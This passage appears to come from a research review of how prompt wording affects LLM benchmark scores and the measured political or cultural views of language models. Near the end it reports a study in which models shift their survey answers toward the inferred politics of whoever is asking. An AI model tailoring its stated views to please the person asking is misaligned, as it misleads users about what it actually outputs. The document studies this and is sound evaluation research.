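Keller and colleagues also demonstrate generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question much as PromptEval does. In tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks, this method gave narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it required more assumptions. It can also show how tasks with the same average score differ. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two BIG-bench Hard tasks on which a set of language models averaged about 83%. The models answered each question more consistently from run to run on the task that involves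 reading small tables than on the one that involves judging logical arguments, but the questions in the table task varied more in difficulty.

The analysis in AI 800-3 divides the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question, with no separate part for templates. An evaluation that follows it with a single template would therefore still leave out the uncertainty due to wording. A companion draft, AI 800-2, covers choosing benchmarks, running tests and reporting results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices as voluntary.

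Many benchmarks report no uncertainty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found error bars "noticeably absent" from traditional question-and-answer tests. In 2026 Messing surveyed ten prominent benchmarks, and only four (AlpacaEval, HELM, Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard) reported a margin of error for item sampling. MMLU, SWE-bench and ARC-AGI reported none. None of the ten included the effect of rewording the tested model's prompt.

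Evaluators also disagree on which template to use. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four public programs that run GPQA Diamond and finds that they differ in template, system prompt or temperature. These differences seem to matter little for current reasoning models on that test, since developers' scores match those from independent runs. When Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, accuracy ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs with the same settings varied about as much.

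For agents, the software around the model can affect scores more than the prompt template does. Epoch AI reports that changing this software, which includes the prompts and available tools, shifted scores on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A margin of error that covers only the wording of the request would leave out most of this variation.

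Evaluators usually run GPQA Diamond 8 to 32 times and average the results. Eight runs with one template reduce the random variation between runs but not the template variance. Using a different template for each run takes the same amount of compute and also divides the template variance by eight. Running one of the templates a second time would give a rough idea of how much of the variation is chance.

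## Questions about opinions and values, which have no right answer

Researchers also use zero-shot prompts to ask models about politics, values and culture, often with questionnaires written for people. These questions have no answer key. If a model agrees with a political statement in one wording and disagrees in another, the results don't show which answer, if either, is typical of it. This differs from mathematics, where solving a problem with one prompt shows that the model can solve it, even if it fails with another.

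The argument that several prompts test ability more fairly doesn't apply here, because there is no best score for a better prompt to bring out. Several prompts are still useful for finding out whether the model has a stable attitude at all, meaning a tendency to give the same answer however the question is worded. An average can hide the lack of one. A model that strongly agrees under five templates and strongly disagrees under five others has an average in the middle of the scale, just like a model that chooses a neutral option every time.

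### Forced choices and open answers

Much of this research uses the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents pick one of four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test then places them on two scales from −10 to 10, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 earlier papers that had given the test to language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick an option.

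Röttger and colleagues first tested ten models without telling them that they had to choose an option. Four models never chose one, and even the most compliant model didn't for about a quarter of the propositions. In a sample of 100 replies that chose no option, the models argued for both sides in 63, argued for one side in 22, and refused outright in only 6. Telling models that they had to choose worked on some but hardly at all on GPT-4. A forced answer can therefore be a position that the model would not have taken in a free reply.

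The researchers then tried ten paraphrases of the opening question on GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) when the prompt asked how it "perceives" the propositions and (−3.2, −4.4) when the prompt asked it to "state" its opinion. These scores are further apart than the ones the test's website gave Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Both models still scored on the libertarian left with every paraphrase. Across the paraphrases, GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14.

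Asking for a blog post or an opinion piece with a clear stance changed the answers again. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions, and Mistral on 23. Neither model moved the other way on any proposition. This pattern looks more like a tendency to agree in multiple-choice tests, or to disagree in essays, than about 20 separate changes of opinion.

Röttger and colleagues note that wording and framing also affect people's survey answers, but they consider the models far less stable. They rely on earlier research for the comparison with people and did not give people the same ten paraphrases, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

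### Survey questions with the options shuffled

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models and recorded the probability of each answer letter. As in tests of knowledge, the models were biased towards certain labels. They favoured the letter A even when it labelled an option further down the list, whereas people tend to favour whichever option comes first.

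To cancel these biases, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options. The base models' averaged answers were close to an even split on every question. This is close to the census data on sex, but not on whether the respondent has given birth in the past year, to which most people answer "no". Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, but even for GPT-4, they were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

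A model that splits its answers evenly can appear to represent a particular group, because it will most resemble whichever group is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in opinion surveys as well as census questions. The opinion surveys are more relevant here because a model has no sex or health insurance, so spreading its answers over the options of a census question is reasonable and is weak evidence of whether it has stable attitudes.

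### Objective and belief-style questions compared

Neither of those experiments shows whether opinion questions are more sensitive to the prompt than questions of fact. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) made the same kinds of change to both. The objective questions came from MMLU, ARC and CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge. The belief-style questions came from the Political Compass Test, ValueBench and the World Values Survey. The study tested instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, but does not give their versions. The models always had to choose one labelled option, and the temperature was set to zero to avoid random sampling.

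For each question and kind of change, they computed

consistency = prompt versions that gave the most common answer ÷ all valid prompt versions

If eight of ten versions produce "agree", the consistency is 80%. This measure needs no correct answer, so it works for both kinds of question.

| Change to the prompt | Belief-style questions | Objective questions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
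| Order of the options | 32.8% | 48.5% | 15.7 |
| Layout | 74.3% | 87.3% | 13.0 |
| Option labels | 77.1% | 82.7% | 5.7 |
| Paraphrase | 88.8% | 93.8% | 5.0 |
| Spelling mistakes | 91.7% | 93.8% | 2.1 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 92.8% | 94.3% | 1.5 |
| Near-synonyms | 93.3% | 93.8% | 0.5 |
| Average | 78.7% | 84.9% | 6.2 |

Answers to belief-style questions were less consistent than answers to questions with a right answer under every kind of prompt change, but most of the gap came from changes in how the prompt presented the options. Replacing words with near-synonyms produced almost no gap.

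The option-order figures should be read with caution because Kamal and colleagues don't explicitly say how they matched shuffled options on questions with no correct answer, though they do explain how they matched substituted labels to the original options. If they compared letters, a model that always chose the same option would look inconsistent whenever that option's letter changed. Without option order, the averages are 86% for belief-style questions and 91% for objective questions, and the gap shrinks to 4.6 points.

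Part of that smaller gap may come from the answer scales. Moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as a full change of answer although the opinion is nearly the same, whereas the options in a knowledge test are usually not neighbouring points on a scale. Counting only changes between agreement and disagreement would show how much of the gap comes from reversals of opinion.

### Wording against differences between models

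Some instability is harmless if the differences between models are much larger. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, checked this for the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places countries on two scales, from survival to self-expression and from traditional to secular values. They asked 12 models ten survey questions on subjects such as trust, national pride and abortion, and computed three standard deviations:

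- Seed variation: the spread of one model's answers to a question over ten runs of the same prompt with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in sampling.
- Prompt variation: the spread of that model's answers over 30 prompt variants, made by combining three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being".
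- Variation between models: the spread of the 12 models' average answers to the question.

They combined these into a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

ratio = (seed variation + prompt variation) ÷ variation between models

Suppose a model's answers on a ten-point scale have a seed variation of 0.3 and a prompt variation of 0.9. If the models' averages have a standard deviation of 1.5, the ratio of the summed variations to that standard deviation is 0.8. If the models are more alike and the standard deviation is 1.0, the ratio rises to 1.2, and one answer from one prompt is a poor guide to how the model differs from the others.

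The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 (42%) of the 117 cases for which Nguyen and Ahmad could calculate it. The median was 0.87 and the highest value 5.56. The ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o, but on only two for the smaller GPT-4o mini. Changing the tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5 3B by at most 0.11.

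These ratios are approximate. Adding the two kinds of noise gives a larger total than the usual method for independent errors, which takes the square root of the sum of their squares. The commercial models also ran at their default temperatures, so their prompt variation can include the effects of random sampling. Nguyen and Ahmad treat Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratios as lower bounds, however, because its provider offers no seed setting, which leaves its seed variation at zero on every question.

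The ratio also describes only a single answer. With a prompt variation of 0.9, the average over 30 randomly chosen prompts would have a standard error of 0.16. Averaging might therefore distinguish models that a single prompt can't. But it would not remove the effect of a tone that shifts most models' answers in the same direction, and the result would depend on how many friendly and combative prompts the evaluator included.

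All the prompts told the model to answer as a human being, and some specified a "world citizen". A world citizen might well report less national pride than an average person, so some of the variation in answers may be a sensible response to a different request. The test measures how the model portrays a respondent more directly than it measures any attitude of the model's own.

Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under every prompt. Nguyen and Ahmad left these cases out because counting a refusal as zero variation would make it look like a perfectly stable opinion. They also could not place two of the 12 models on the map because of refusals. The other ten all fell in the self-expressive half, so the general direction is much better established than any one model's position.

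Other studies also find that rewording questions changes some results but leaves the broad pattern stable. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), answers to the official and paraphrased Political Compass questions correlated at 0.79 to 0.97, but the rewording substantially changed some models' estimated positions. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) reports that smaller models sometimes reversed their vote on a motion after a paraphrase, though the overall political pattern held.

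### No settled view, or a test that misses it

Unstable answers can mean that the model has no settled view and produces a new answer for each prompt. They can also mean that the model has a consistent tendency that the questionnaire fails to measure.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recounts a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers, too, were often barely related when they were asked the same political questions at different times. Many respondents seemed to answer despite having no opinion. Such answers, called non-attitudes, don't last, don't fit with answers to related questions and don't predict behaviour. Researchers can look for each of these signs in a model.

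*Utility Engineering* (2025) reported that large models have coherent preferences, and that GPT-4o ranked human lives by country. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with and without a neutral option. GPT-4o again favoured some countries when it had to choose, but it chose "no preference" for every pair when that option was available. Khan and colleagues conclude that models largely construct such answers in response to the format. But GPT-4o could also have a settled view that all lives are equal, which the forced choice had no way of recording. Offering the neutral option where one choice is obviously better, such as saving a thousand lives rather than one, would help show whether GPT-4o picks it whenever a question is sensitive.

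Changing the prompt can also shift a model's answers in a consistent direction. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put 500 survey questions that divide Democrats and Republicans to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the ordinary prompt, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. This fell to 14% to 43% when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to 85% to 93% when they claimed to be a progressive Democrat. Törnberg and Schimmel compare this to interviewer effects, in which people adjust their answers to whoever seems to be asking.

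Random answers would not shift in the same direction in all six models. The models consistently tend to adapt to the person asking, a pattern that a single political score can't represent. Törnberg and Schimmel also argue that the ordinary prompt already implies a left-leaning researcher, because the models mostly picked the Democratic answer when asked what the person wanted to hear. That evidence is weaker, since a model's description of the person asking may not reflect what determines its answers.

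Repeating a prompt can reveal random variation, but at temperature zero, getting the same answer each time is weak evidence of a settled view. A model that gives "agree" a probability of 51% and "disagree" 49% will then always agree, and a tiny edit to the prompt can reverse its answer. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, found that lowering the temperature shifted uncertainty from random variation to prompt sensitivity. The underlying probabilities are better evidence where an evaluator can get them.

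Debevc and colleagues also checked whether answers to related questions fit together. They gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models the Political Compass Test in 300 combinations of language, wording and layout, and counted how often the most probable answer to an economic proposition leaned left. Answers unrelated to the content would lean left 50% of the time. The smallest Gemma model scored exactly 50%, so its position near the centre is not evidence of moderate views. The largest scored 71%. A model with a firm mixture of left-wing and right-wing views could also score 50%, but it would give the same answer to each proposition across prompts.

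The remaining sign is behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the one they chose. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, which is evidence of stable dispositions, although about kinds of work rather than politics. The equivalent for political views is to examine what a model writes when users ask for essays, information or advice. This also needs several prompts, because *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) found that fill-in templates and more natural requests written by a language model gave systematically different estimates of the same model's stance.

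If a model's essays and advice consistently favour one side while its questionnaire answers vary, the variation probably comes from the questionnaire. If its answers vary unpredictably in every format, even when the same person asks, the model more likely has no settled view. This can differ from one question to the next, as it did for the models Röttger and colleagues tested, so evaluators need to report how stable the answers to each question are as well as the model's overall political or cultural position.
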